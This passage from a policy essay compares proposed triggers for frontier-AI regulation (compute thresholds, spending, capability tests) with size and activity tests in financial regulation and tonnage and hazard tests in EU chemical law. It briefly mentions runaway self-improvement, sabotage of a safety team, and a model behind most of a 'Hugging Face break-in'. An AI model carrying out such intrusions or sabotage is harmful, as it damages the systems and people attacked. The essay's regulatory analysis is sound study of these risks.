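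This is a general trigger for a specific danger, runaway self-improvement. The duty would begin when a model was much stronger than its predecessors, whether or not anyone had shown that it was good at AI research. A general trigger is easier to defend here than for biology, because a model that is better at most things is very likely to be better at AI research too. The weak point is the phrase "much stronger", because a series of small updates might never qualify unless the law compared each version with the last one that had gone through a waiting period.

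### Who keeps the definition current

Most of these laws and bills assign an official or agency to review the compute threshold but give them little power to change it. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The Great American AI Act draft would have the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) make similar recommendations every year from 2028. Under an earlier federal bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

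The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold directly, but not lower it. The official would have to aim for a threshold that includes the models that present catastrophic risk, and take better algorithms into account. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Removing the word "increase" from the bill would fix this problem, though a later rule might then cover companies that the original threshold left out.

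The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to write a capability-based definition in consultation with the private sector. CAISI already tests frontier models by agreement with developers, so it would know sooner than Congress when a model trained with little compute had acquired a dangerous skill. But changing the definition would change who has to obey the law, and the companies CAISI consults would have a stake in the outcome. Congress could limit that risk by specifying the harms in the statute, as the existing bills do, and letting CAISI decide which tests and scores indicate them. Congress could also keep a compute threshold to determine which models CAISI tests.

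## Size and activity in the regulation of large financial firms

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted stricter rules for any firm whose failure could bring down the financial system. They could identify these firms by size, which works like a general-capability trigger because it is a proxy for many dangers at once, or by what the firms do, such as borrowing overnight to buy assets that are hard to sell.

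The 2008 financial crisis offered evidence both for regulating firms by size and for regulating them by activity. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, spread panic through the markets when it went bankrupt. The insurer AIG was larger still, but it needed a rescue mainly because of two activities, lending out securities and selling credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults). The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund with about $62 billion, had put little more than 1% of its money into Lehman's debt. When that debt became worthless, investors fled money-market funds in general, a panic that the size of any one fund doesn't explain, and the government had to guarantee the whole industry.

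### The Council's first screen

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 automatically applied stricter rules to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. For large insurers, asset managers and other firms that are not banks, the Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate an individual company for supervision by the Federal Reserve if the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

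The Council began with a numerical screen, which FSOC's *Staff Guidance Methodologies Relating to Stage 1 Thresholds* (2015) sets out. A company went on to the next stage if it had $50 billion in total assets and also met any one of five other tests:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps that pay out if the company itself defaults
- $3.5 billion of liabilities on derivatives
- $20 billion of debt
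- assets at least 15 times its equity (the owners' own stake)
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10% of its assets

A hypothetical lender with $60 billion in assets, $5 billion in equity and $12 billion of debt, $7 billion of it due within a year, would pass to the next stage because its short-term debt is 11.7% of its assets. Its total debt and its ratio of assets to equity, 12 to 1, are both too low to qualify it. A fund with $45 billion in assets and only $1 billion in equity would not pass, although a fall of little more than 2% in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity. The Council kept the discretion to examine such a firm anyway.

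The staff designed the screen so that anyone could calculate the result from existing data. It was a filter that led only to closer review, much like the one Heim and Koessler propose for compute. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb reported that the Council estimated the screen would select fewer than 50 companies. The Council then studied those companies using information that regulators mostly already had, and invited the ones that still looked dangerous to submit their own evidence. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013, and MetLife in 2014.

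GE Capital sold more than half of its assets and cut its short-term borrowing, which led the Financial Stability Oversight Council to rescind the company's designation as systemically important in 2016. Regulators should welcome this kind of avoidance, because the company became less dangerous as it shrank.

### Why MetLife won

The Council told MetLife, a large life insurer, in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation. It met MetLife's representatives 12 times, received more than 21,000 pages from the company, and voted 9–1 for designation in December 2014. MetLife challenged the decision in court, and in March 2016 a federal judge rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016).

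Collyer accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the Council could designate, but she faulted how the Council had reached its decision. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, using measures such as debt and short-term funding. In MetLife's case, it assumed the distress and examined only the consequences. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives reasons, but the Council insisted that it had changed nothing.

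The Council had also promised to show that the damage to the economy would be significant. Instead, it added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would lose. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction", Collyer wrote. Suppose a bank has lent an insurer $10 billion and holds $9 billion of the insurer's bonds as security. The bank's exposure is $10 billion, but it would lose only about $1 billion if the bonds kept their value. MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion for security of this kind. The Council replied that lenders who sold the bonds in a hurry would push down prices and hurt other holders. That is a reasonable argument, but the Council had not estimated this effect either.

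The last ground was the Council's refusal to consider MetLife's claim that designation would cost it billions of dollars. The Council had refused because the Dodd-Frank Act didn't require it to consider cost. Collyer relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about power plants and held that an agency could not count the benefits of a rule and ignore the costs.

The judgment makes designation hard, because nobody can forecast with much confidence how a crisis would spread from one insurer. The Council's lawyer complained of an "unduly high and falsely precise standard". But the ruling on vulnerability and losses held the Council to its own promises, so in principle the Council could avoid that requirement by openly changing its guidance. No higher court settled the matter, because the government dropped its appeal in 2018.

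The case is more relevant to the EU AI Act's individual designations than to its compute presumption. Above 10²⁵ operations, the developer has to rebut the presumption. To designate an efficient model below that figure, the European Commission has to justify the designation itself, as the Council did, and a new model may be out of date in less than 17 months.

### From firms to activities and back

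By the end of 2018 the Council had released its last designated company. A year later it adopted guidance that dropped the numerical first screen and put activities first. If many firms were engaged in a dangerous activity, the Council would ask the regulators responsible for that activity to address it. It would turn to an individual company "only if a potential risk or threat cannot be adequately addressed" that way (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). It would also weigh costs against benefits and estimate how likely the company was to fall into financial distress, two things it had failed to do for MetLife.

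In November 2023, under President Biden, the Council reversed most of this. It stopped treating designation as a last resort and dropped the estimate of likelihood and the commitment to weigh costs. In March 2026, under President Trump, it proposed to restore all three (Federal Register, 2026). The proposal would also raise the standard of harm. Since 2023, the Council has asked whether a company could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. Under the proposal, the damage to the economy would have to be severe.

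The Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). A summary of its next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), mentions no vote on it. The 2023 guidance therefore still seems to be in force, although the Council's members don't support it. The SEC's chairman, who sits on the Council, called designation "misguided from the start" (SEC, 2025) and warned that an activist Council could use it against companies it disliked.

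None of these changes has led to a new designation, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that there has been none for over a decade. The Council's committee for designations is required by its charter to meet every quarter. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of inspectors general, found that the committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024 because it had no company to discuss. The inspectors were satisfied that other committees were monitoring risks. Eight months of that period fell under the 2023 guidance, so easing the formal requirements for designation did not by itself produce any.

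There is a good argument for the activities-based approach, since a rule for all money-market funds would have done more in 2008 than a rule for the largest one. But the Council usually can't write such rules itself. It has to persuade another agency, and the 2026 proposal would let it request a written reply by a deadline. Like any list, the approach also covers only activities that someone has already recognised as dangerous. A firm can be dangerous because of how several ordinary activities combine, and an agency responsible for only one of them may not notice.

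### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

Banks, unlike insurers, were subject to simple size thresholds, and in 2018 Congress raised the main one from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion, but in 2019 it sorted large banks into four categories and gave most banks of that size the lightest treatment. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold but more than four times the old one.

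Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on its largest group of bonds were about $15 billion, against roughly $16 billion of equity. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, and its customers knew one another. They withdrew $42 billion in a day. To stop the panic from spreading, the government guaranteed every deposit at the bank, using a power reserved for threats to the whole financial system. The triggers for stricter regulation had therefore missed a bank whose failure the government treated as a systemic threat.

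It is less clear that the threshold caused the failure. The Federal Reserve's (2023) review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, listed first the failure of the bank's directors and managers to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find. Its remaining conclusion was that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, describes this as the review's most interesting and also most nebulous conclusion. Barr also wrote that the failure had "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve’s tailoring framework", meaning the 2019 categories (quoted in Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*).

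Later reviews put more of the blame on supervisors. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the lighter rules for weak supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, then ordered a new review from an outside firm and announced its initial findings in September (Bowman, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). One finding was that supervisory staff knew or should have known about key vulnerabilities, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman cited the review to Congress in support of a reorganisation of bank supervision.

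Some of these reviewers had an interest in the outcome. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators point out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes, and that the outside firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who designed them. They add that several government reviews had named those changes as a key contributor to the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, however, describes the 2023 review as a hurried internal exercise of limited scope.

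When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, a fact that supports the critics of supervision. The regulator already knew of many problems at the bank, so it would have learned little more under a lower threshold. But a lower threshold would have brought stricter liquidity rules, which might have forced the bank to act.

The bank also grew faster than the rules took effect. Its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, while the rules relied on averages over several quarters and then allowed long transition periods. The Federal Reserve would not have run its first stress test of the bank until 2024, a year after it failed. Even an earlier test might have missed the problem, because interest rates stayed close to zero in the severe scenario for 2022. A size threshold can subject a firm to testing, but regulators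 still have to choose a test that covers the firm's risks.

### A score with five parts

Regulators of the world's largest banks combine size with other measures. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a sample of large banks. A bank whose average share is at least 1.3% is a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital.

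| | Size | Links | Hard to replace | Complexity | Cross-border | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Aspen | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Rowan is twice as large as Aspen but stays off the list. Rowan might be a savings bank that lends to households in one country. Aspen trades with other banks worldwide and has to hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

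The score is a simple average of five categories, so a bank can be critical in one respect and still fall below the threshold. Suppose a third bank accounts for 8% of the category for services that are hard to replace, which includes payments, and 0.2% of each of the other four. The Committee caps that category at 5%, so the bank scores (5 + 4 × 0.2) / 5, or 1.16%, which is below the threshold. National supervisors can use their judgement to add such a bank. Any averaged benchmark score would need a similar safeguard.

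Size also largely determines which banks require detailed data collection, since the sample consists mainly of the 75 largest, but it makes up only a fifth of each bank's score. The measures other than size have given banks more ways to manage their scores. Some banks cut back certain trades just before the end of the year, when the data are measured, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

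### Insurers: from a list to monitoring

In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, also listed nine insurers, including MetLife, as systemically important. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted a different approach in 2019, reasoning that insurers can endanger the financial system by all doing the same thing at once, as well as by failing individually. For instance, if many life insurers had to sell the same kind of bond in a downturn, its price could collapse even if no single insurer was especially large. The Board suspended its list and abandoned it in 2022.

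Under the newer approach, supervisors collect data each year on the whole sector and on several dozen large international insurers, look for activities where risk is building up, and decide together how to respond. They still choose the individual insurers partly by total assets, but size no longer puts a company on a public list with heavier duties. This arrangement suits an industry whose dangers develop slowly, but it depends on supervisors acting in time on what they see, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not do.

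### Regulating AI developers as firms

The closest AI counterpart to these rules is the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of their models. The sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. It has no compute threshold, unlike the state laws, which sort developers by revenue only after they meet one. Ball had criticized compute thresholds in 2024.

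Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case on a comparison between banks and medicines. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little once it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself, rather than only its products, because something the bank does elsewhere can make those products dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like banking. A developer might fail to guard a secret training method or let a saboteur into its safety team, and no property of any one model would reveal either problem. They also imagine a company with a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. Each might pass its own test, but using them together would be dangerous.

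They also argue that a trigger based on dangerous capabilities gives a developer a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would bring the developer under the law. A spending trigger removes that incentive because coverage doesn't depend on test results. Planned spending is also known before training starts, and a trigger that counts it would catch a fast-growing company sooner than the bank rules caught Silicon Valley Bank.

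A company could develop dangerous models while spending less than $1 billion a year. At less than $4 million each for the chips, that would pay for about 250 training runs of 10²⁵ operations. A small company that distilled a frontier model would be exempt. So would the maker of a narrow biology model, however much it spent, because the sample text counts only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their rule should be the only one, and they leave narrow systems aside. They accept that the rule will not cover smaller firms, and see an advantage in letting a regulator with few experts concentrate on a handful of companies.

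Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is hard to decide what counts as training compute, but it is also hard to decide what counts as spending. A company may use the same data centre for research and for serving customers, or pay an affiliate to do the training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition of covered research also depends on whether a model is meant to reason roughly as well as a typical person, a test that a court would find no easier to apply than a count of operations. They are probably right that these questions would matter less often for spending, because few developers' spending is likely to stay close to $1 billion for long.

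More seriously, supervising a company works only while the company controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify copies that the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw. An open-weight model is therefore more like a drug that has left the factory than like a bank account, so the product comparison that Ball and Ramakrishnan reject fits it rather well.

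### What a balance sheet measures

The analogy with banking holds best for the first step. Total assets are easy to look up and hard to hide. Large amounts of spending or compute are too, if the regulator has access to a company's accounts and cloud bills. In both fields, an agency with few staff can use these measures to decide where to look.

The comparison between asset thresholds and compute thresholds is weaker when the number is used to gauge harm. A balance sheet lists what a firm owns and owes. If a bank with $209 billion in assets and $16 billion in equity collapses, its depositors and other creditors can lose at most about $193 billion directly, though a panic may add to the damage. In the MetLife case, Collyer objected that such figures overstate the likely losses, but they still set an upper limit on creditors' direct losses. A count of training operations provides no similar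 limit on harm because it measures only the computation that went into a model.

Size is also part of the reason a bank is dangerous, so a bank that shrinks to get below a threshold usually becomes safer, as GE Capital did. A developer that uses better methods to get below a compute or spending threshold may still have a model as dangerous as before. A thief who copies a model's weights also gets the whole model without spending anything on training, while a stolen copy of a bank's balance sheet could not cause a second crisis.

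A few measures used for AI come closer to measuring exposure, such as the number of people who use a model or the sensitive systems it can reach. These would suit a rule about outages or a fault that spreads through thousands of businesses at once, which Ball and Ramakrishnan compare to the failure of a large bank. Like the user counts in the AI Act, they are a poor guide to the danger of biological weapons.

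## Tonnage and hazard in chemical regulation

Bank regulators had to choose among a few dozen firms, whereas chemical regulators in the EU faced tens of thousands of substances that companies were selling and nobody had tested thoroughly. The EU responded with *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", forbids companies to make or sell a substance that requires registration until they have registered it.

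How much a company has to find out about a substance depends on how many tonnes of it the company makes or imports. Most of the limits on the substance's use depend on its hazard, meaning the harm it can cause.

### More tonnes, more tests

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it. Testing requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, explains that these requirements are cumulative, so a company at 100 tonnes also needs the data for the two lower bands.

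| Tonnes a year | Main additions on health | Main additions on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, effects of a single dose | Short-term harm to water fleas and algae; whether the substance breaks down easily |
| 10 | Effects of 28 days of doses, damage to genes in mammalian cells, a first screen for reproductive harm | Short-term harm to fish; breakdown in water |
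| 100 | Effects of 90 days of doses, harm to unborn animals | Long-term harm to aquatic life; build-up in fish |
| 1,000 | Harm to the unborn of a second species, reproduction across generations, in some cases cancer | Long-term harm to life in soil and sediment |

Companies can replace some of these tests with computer models or with results from similar substances. At 10 tonnes and above, they must also write a chemical safety report, which assesses the risks and explains how to control them. Before starting any of the long animal studies at 100 tonnes and above, a company sends a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which decides whether the study is necessary.

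The recitals to *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* give two reasons for using quantity. It indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed to a substance, and a minimum volume ensures that companies can afford to assess it. If a set of tests costs €200,000, it adds €100,000 per tonne for a company that makes two tonnes a year, but only €100 per tonne for one that makes 2,000.

A substance's risk depends on both its hazard and people's exposure to it, and tonnage is a rough guide to exposure. A factory may turn 5,000 tonnes of one chemical into another inside sealed pipes, while five tonnes of a fragrance end up on people's skin. REACH partly corrects for this by applying lighter rules to chemicals that a factory uses up under strict control. But it counts tonnes separately for each company, so ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, nine tonnes in total,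 and none would have to register it.

In the lowest tonnage band, REACH bases its data requirements on both quantity and an initial estimate of hazard. For substances that were on the market before the law, a company with less than 10 tonnes needs new toxicity data only if the substance is a priority, for example because a computer model predicts that it causes cancer. However, ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) tells companies to submit all relevant information they have, even if their tonnage band doesn't require it.

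### How a test result becomes a ban

A separate EU law on classification, labelling and packaging applies at any tonnage. A company that sells five kilograms of a corrosive liquid must label it as corrosive. For health hazards, though, the company generally classifies a substance using existing information and doesn't have to run new tests, so a bottle may lack a cancer warning because nobody has checked whether its contents cause cancer.

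REACH has stricter rules for substances of very high concern. Most of these cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, or persist in the environment and build up in living things. If the EU puts such a substance on the authorisation list, companies may not use it after a set date without permission. The Commission grants permission only if the risks are adequately controlled, or if the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. The EU can also restrict a substance, banning some or all of its uses after assessing the risks. Neither authorisation nor restriction has a minimum tonnage.

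A hypothetical solvent shows how the triggers connect. Its maker starts by producing 800 kilograms a year, too little to require registration, and knows of no reason to put a health warning on the label. Sales grow to 40 tonnes, which makes a screen for reproductive harm compulsory, and the rats in the test have unusually small litters. At 120 tonnes, the company has to propose a full study of harm to unborn animals. ECHA approves the proposal, and the study finds malformations.

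The EU then classifies the solvent as toxic to reproduction, so every seller must warn customers. Later, the EU identifies it as a substance of very high concern and adds it to the authorisation list. If the company cut production back to 500 kilograms, it would fall below the registration threshold, but it would still need authorisation unless it used the solvent only for small-scale research. The same would be true of a competitor that had never made enough of the solvent to be required to test it.

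The quantity trigger led to the study that made the hazard trigger possible. If sales had stopped at 40 tonnes, the full study might never have taken place. ECHA and national authorities can demand more data at lower tonnages, but only if they have some reason to suspect a substance, and in this case the only reason was the screening test at 10 tonnes.

### The Seveso sum

REACH uses the same four thresholds for nearly every substance, whereas the EU's rules on industrial accidents set a different threshold for each hazard. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III, divides sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances into two tiers. Lower-tier sites must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier sites must also produce a detailed safety report and emergency plans.

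| Substance | Lower-tier limit (tonnes) | Upper-tier limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Dioxins and similar compounds | none | 0.001 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Under the EU's Seveso III Directive, the upper-tier limit for petrol is 25 million times the limit for dioxins. For substances it doesn't name, the directive sets limits by hazard class, such as a lower-tier limit of 50 tonnes and an upper-tier limit of 200 tonnes for many toxic substances.

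A site could hold several substances just below their limits and be as dangerous as a site that exceeds one of them. The directive therefore adds fractions:

Sum = q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the largest quantity of a substance likely to be on the site at one time, and Q is its limit. The directive applies if the sum is at least 1. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia has a lower-tier sum of 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the directive covers it, even though neither substance reaches its own limit. The upper-tier sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site has only the lower-tier duties.

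Operators calculate the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and do not combine the results. Suppose a site has 25 tonnes of a toxic powder with a limit of 50 tonnes, and 3,000 tonnes of a flammable liquid with a limit of 5,000. The health sum is 0.5 and the physical sum is 0.6. Neither sum reaches 1, so the directive doesn't apply. Separate sums make sense if the two dangers are unrelated, but less sense if a fire in the liquid could spread the powder over a town.

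Seveso also covers some unclassified substances, such as industrial waste. The operator provisionally assigns such a substance to the closest category if it probably has similar potential to cause a major accident, but this depends on somebody already suspecting that it is dangerous.

### Small amounts, bad data and mixtures

REACH is weakest where a substance is very potent and companies make little of it. Suppose half a tonne of one substance is sold each year, and it is 1,000 times as potent as another that sells 100 tonnes. If the same share of each reaches people, the first does five times as much harm, but only the second requires registration. REACH collects little information about substances below one tonne, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

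Some large-volume products are exempt too. REACH left out polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, until the EU could find a practical way to select the risky ones, which it hasn't done in nearly 20 years.

Companies above the threshold must submit a registration file, but submitting one does not show that it is adequate. A trigger that depends on companies' own data therefore needs inspectors who can find the gaps. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment concluded in 2018 that about a third of the registrations it examined for substances above 1,000 tonnes did not meet the information requirements. ECHA originally had to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020.

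REACH also mostly assesses substances one at a time, while people are exposed to many at once. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) describes a proposal from European scientists for a "mixture allocation factor" to cover these accidental combinations. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) traces the idea to the "risk cup" that American regulators developed for pesticides, which sets one limit on total exposure from all sources.

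Suppose people are exposed to four chemicals at 90%, 30%, 20% and 20% of their safe levels. Each chemical passes individually, but if their effects add up, the total is 160%. A uniform safety factor of four would limit each chemical to 25%, so the makers of the first two would have to reduce exposure. Regulators could instead allocate the whole reduction to the first chemical, cutting it from 90% to 30% and the total to 100%. The Seveso Directive already adds fractions to assess accident hazards, but this is easier because one operator knows what is on the site.

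### PFAS

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They make pans non-stick and clothes waterproof, and many take so long to break down that people call them "forever chemicals". Companies began selling them around 1950. By the time researchers had linked one of the best-known, PFOA, to kidney cancer, it was in the blood of almost all Americans.

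Tonnage thresholds would have required tests of the main PFAS, since companies made them in large amounts, but the standard tests might not have revealed the full hazard. Regulators often screened for build-up in the body by measuring how readily a chemical dissolves in fat. Many PFAS bind to proteins in the blood instead, so this test underestimated how much they build up.

The danger of PFAS was partly foreseeable. The manufacturer 3M found fluorinated chemicals in its workers' blood in the 1970s, but much of the industry's evidence reached regulators only around 2000. A duty to disclose such findings would have helped even without a better test.

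Regulators also moved slowly because they regulated the chemicals one at a time. When they restricted one PFAS, manufacturers could switch to a closely related chemical with less evidence of harm. In 2023, authorities in five European countries proposed restricting the whole family based on its chemical structure. The rule would not require separate proof of harm for each of the roughly 10,000 chemicals, but it would also restrict some that are harmless. New York's abandoned clause on distilled models would also have applied without proof of danger.

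The EU's environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, wants to adopt restrictions on PFAS by the end of 2026, according to Table.Briefings' *REACH* (2026). Restrictions usually come slowly. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counts 11 since 2022, or two or three a year, with six more in the final stages as of July.

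### The revision that stopped

The Commission announced a major revision of REACH in 2020 and postponed it several times. Its quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected a first version in September 2025 (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). On 27 April 2026 Roswall told a committee of the European Parliament that the Commission had decided "to not open REACH at this point". She said industry needed certainty and predictability (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). The German chemical industry association welcomed the decision.

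Civil-society groups had complained about the industry's influence. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, and 14 with civil society.

The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without the full legislative procedure. According to National Law Review, polymer registration is no longer under consideration, but the Commission could still require more data in the low tonnage bands. That would partly address the problem of potent substances, but not for those below one tonne. Lorusso thinks a mixture factor is also worth watching, although it is unclear whether the Commission will propose one.

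EU ministers also approved a delay to revised labelling rules from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). Britain has its own version of REACH, with deadlines for submitting data that depend on both tonnage and hazard. Ranger reports that Britain has moved the first of these from October 2026 to October 2029.

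### What carries over to AI

Leigh Dodds applied this precedent to AI in a blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* (2020). Dodds presents the comparison as a thought experiment, not a detailed proposal, and highlights the principle of "no data, no market", which makes companies collect evidence about their own products. An AI law based on this principle would keep a model off the market until its developer had filed test results. Without a minimum size, however, the law would make small developers pay for testing, which compute thresholds are meant to prevent.

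Heim and Koessler take their main chemical example from contaminated land, but they also mention a privacy rule that is closer to REACH. EU law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process certain personal data "on a large scale", and most member states define large scale by the number of people whose data the organisation holds. Like tonnage, that number measures how widely harm could spread.

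*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. In REACH, exposure ought to attract scrutiny, and regulators can measure tonnage. Tonnage limits exposure, because people cannot be exposed to more of a substance than companies have made. Training compute sets no such limit on the number of people a model affects. Millions of people may download a model trained with 10²³ operations, while one trained with 10²⁶ may never be released.

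Tonnage is a proxy for exposure, but it leaves out hazard, the other part of risk. Compute is only a rough proxy for hazard, and a less reliable one than tonnage is for exposure.

| Measure | What it indicates about exposure | What it indicates about hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes a year | An upper limit | Nothing |
| Seveso fraction | How much an accident could release | The limit for each substance reflects its hazard |
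| Training compute | Nothing | A loose link through general ability |
| Number of users | A rough estimate | Nothing |
| Biology test | Nothing | One specific hazard |

A closer AI equivalent of REACH's bands would require more testing as a model gained users, say at 10,000, a million and 100 million. Companies have time to do the tests REACH requires because a substance usually takes years to grow from one tonne to 1,000. A chatbot can gain a million users within a week of its release, so a developer would have to limit access until it had finished the tests for the next band. Limiting access would not work for open-weight models, because anyone can copy them, whereas more of a chemical has to be manufactured.

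Seveso's separate limits for each hazard resemble developers' separate thresholds for biology and hacking. Its method of adding fractions is harder to apply to AI. Adding works for chemicals because a chlorine leak and an ammonia leak each do some harm, and the harms add up. If a model were 60% of the way to a dangerous level at finding software flaws and 50% of the way at exploiting them, the sum would be 1.1, but an attacker who can't finish either step achieves nothing. For skills like these, the weaker score may be a better guide than the sum.

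REACH also exempts small-scale research, reasonably assuming that a few hundred kilograms of a chemical in a laboratory will expose few people to it. The same assumption can't justify the AI Act's exemption for research models, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers.

The biggest practical difference between chemicals and AI models is how long a test result stays valid. A molecule is the same whoever makes it, so companies that register the same substance can share one set of studies, and a finding that it harms unborn animals applies to all of them permanently. Each developer's model is different, and the same model can gain abilities from further training or new tools. If a developer followed REACH's method, testing a product once and then adding studies as sales grew, it would often be relying on results for a model it no longer sold.
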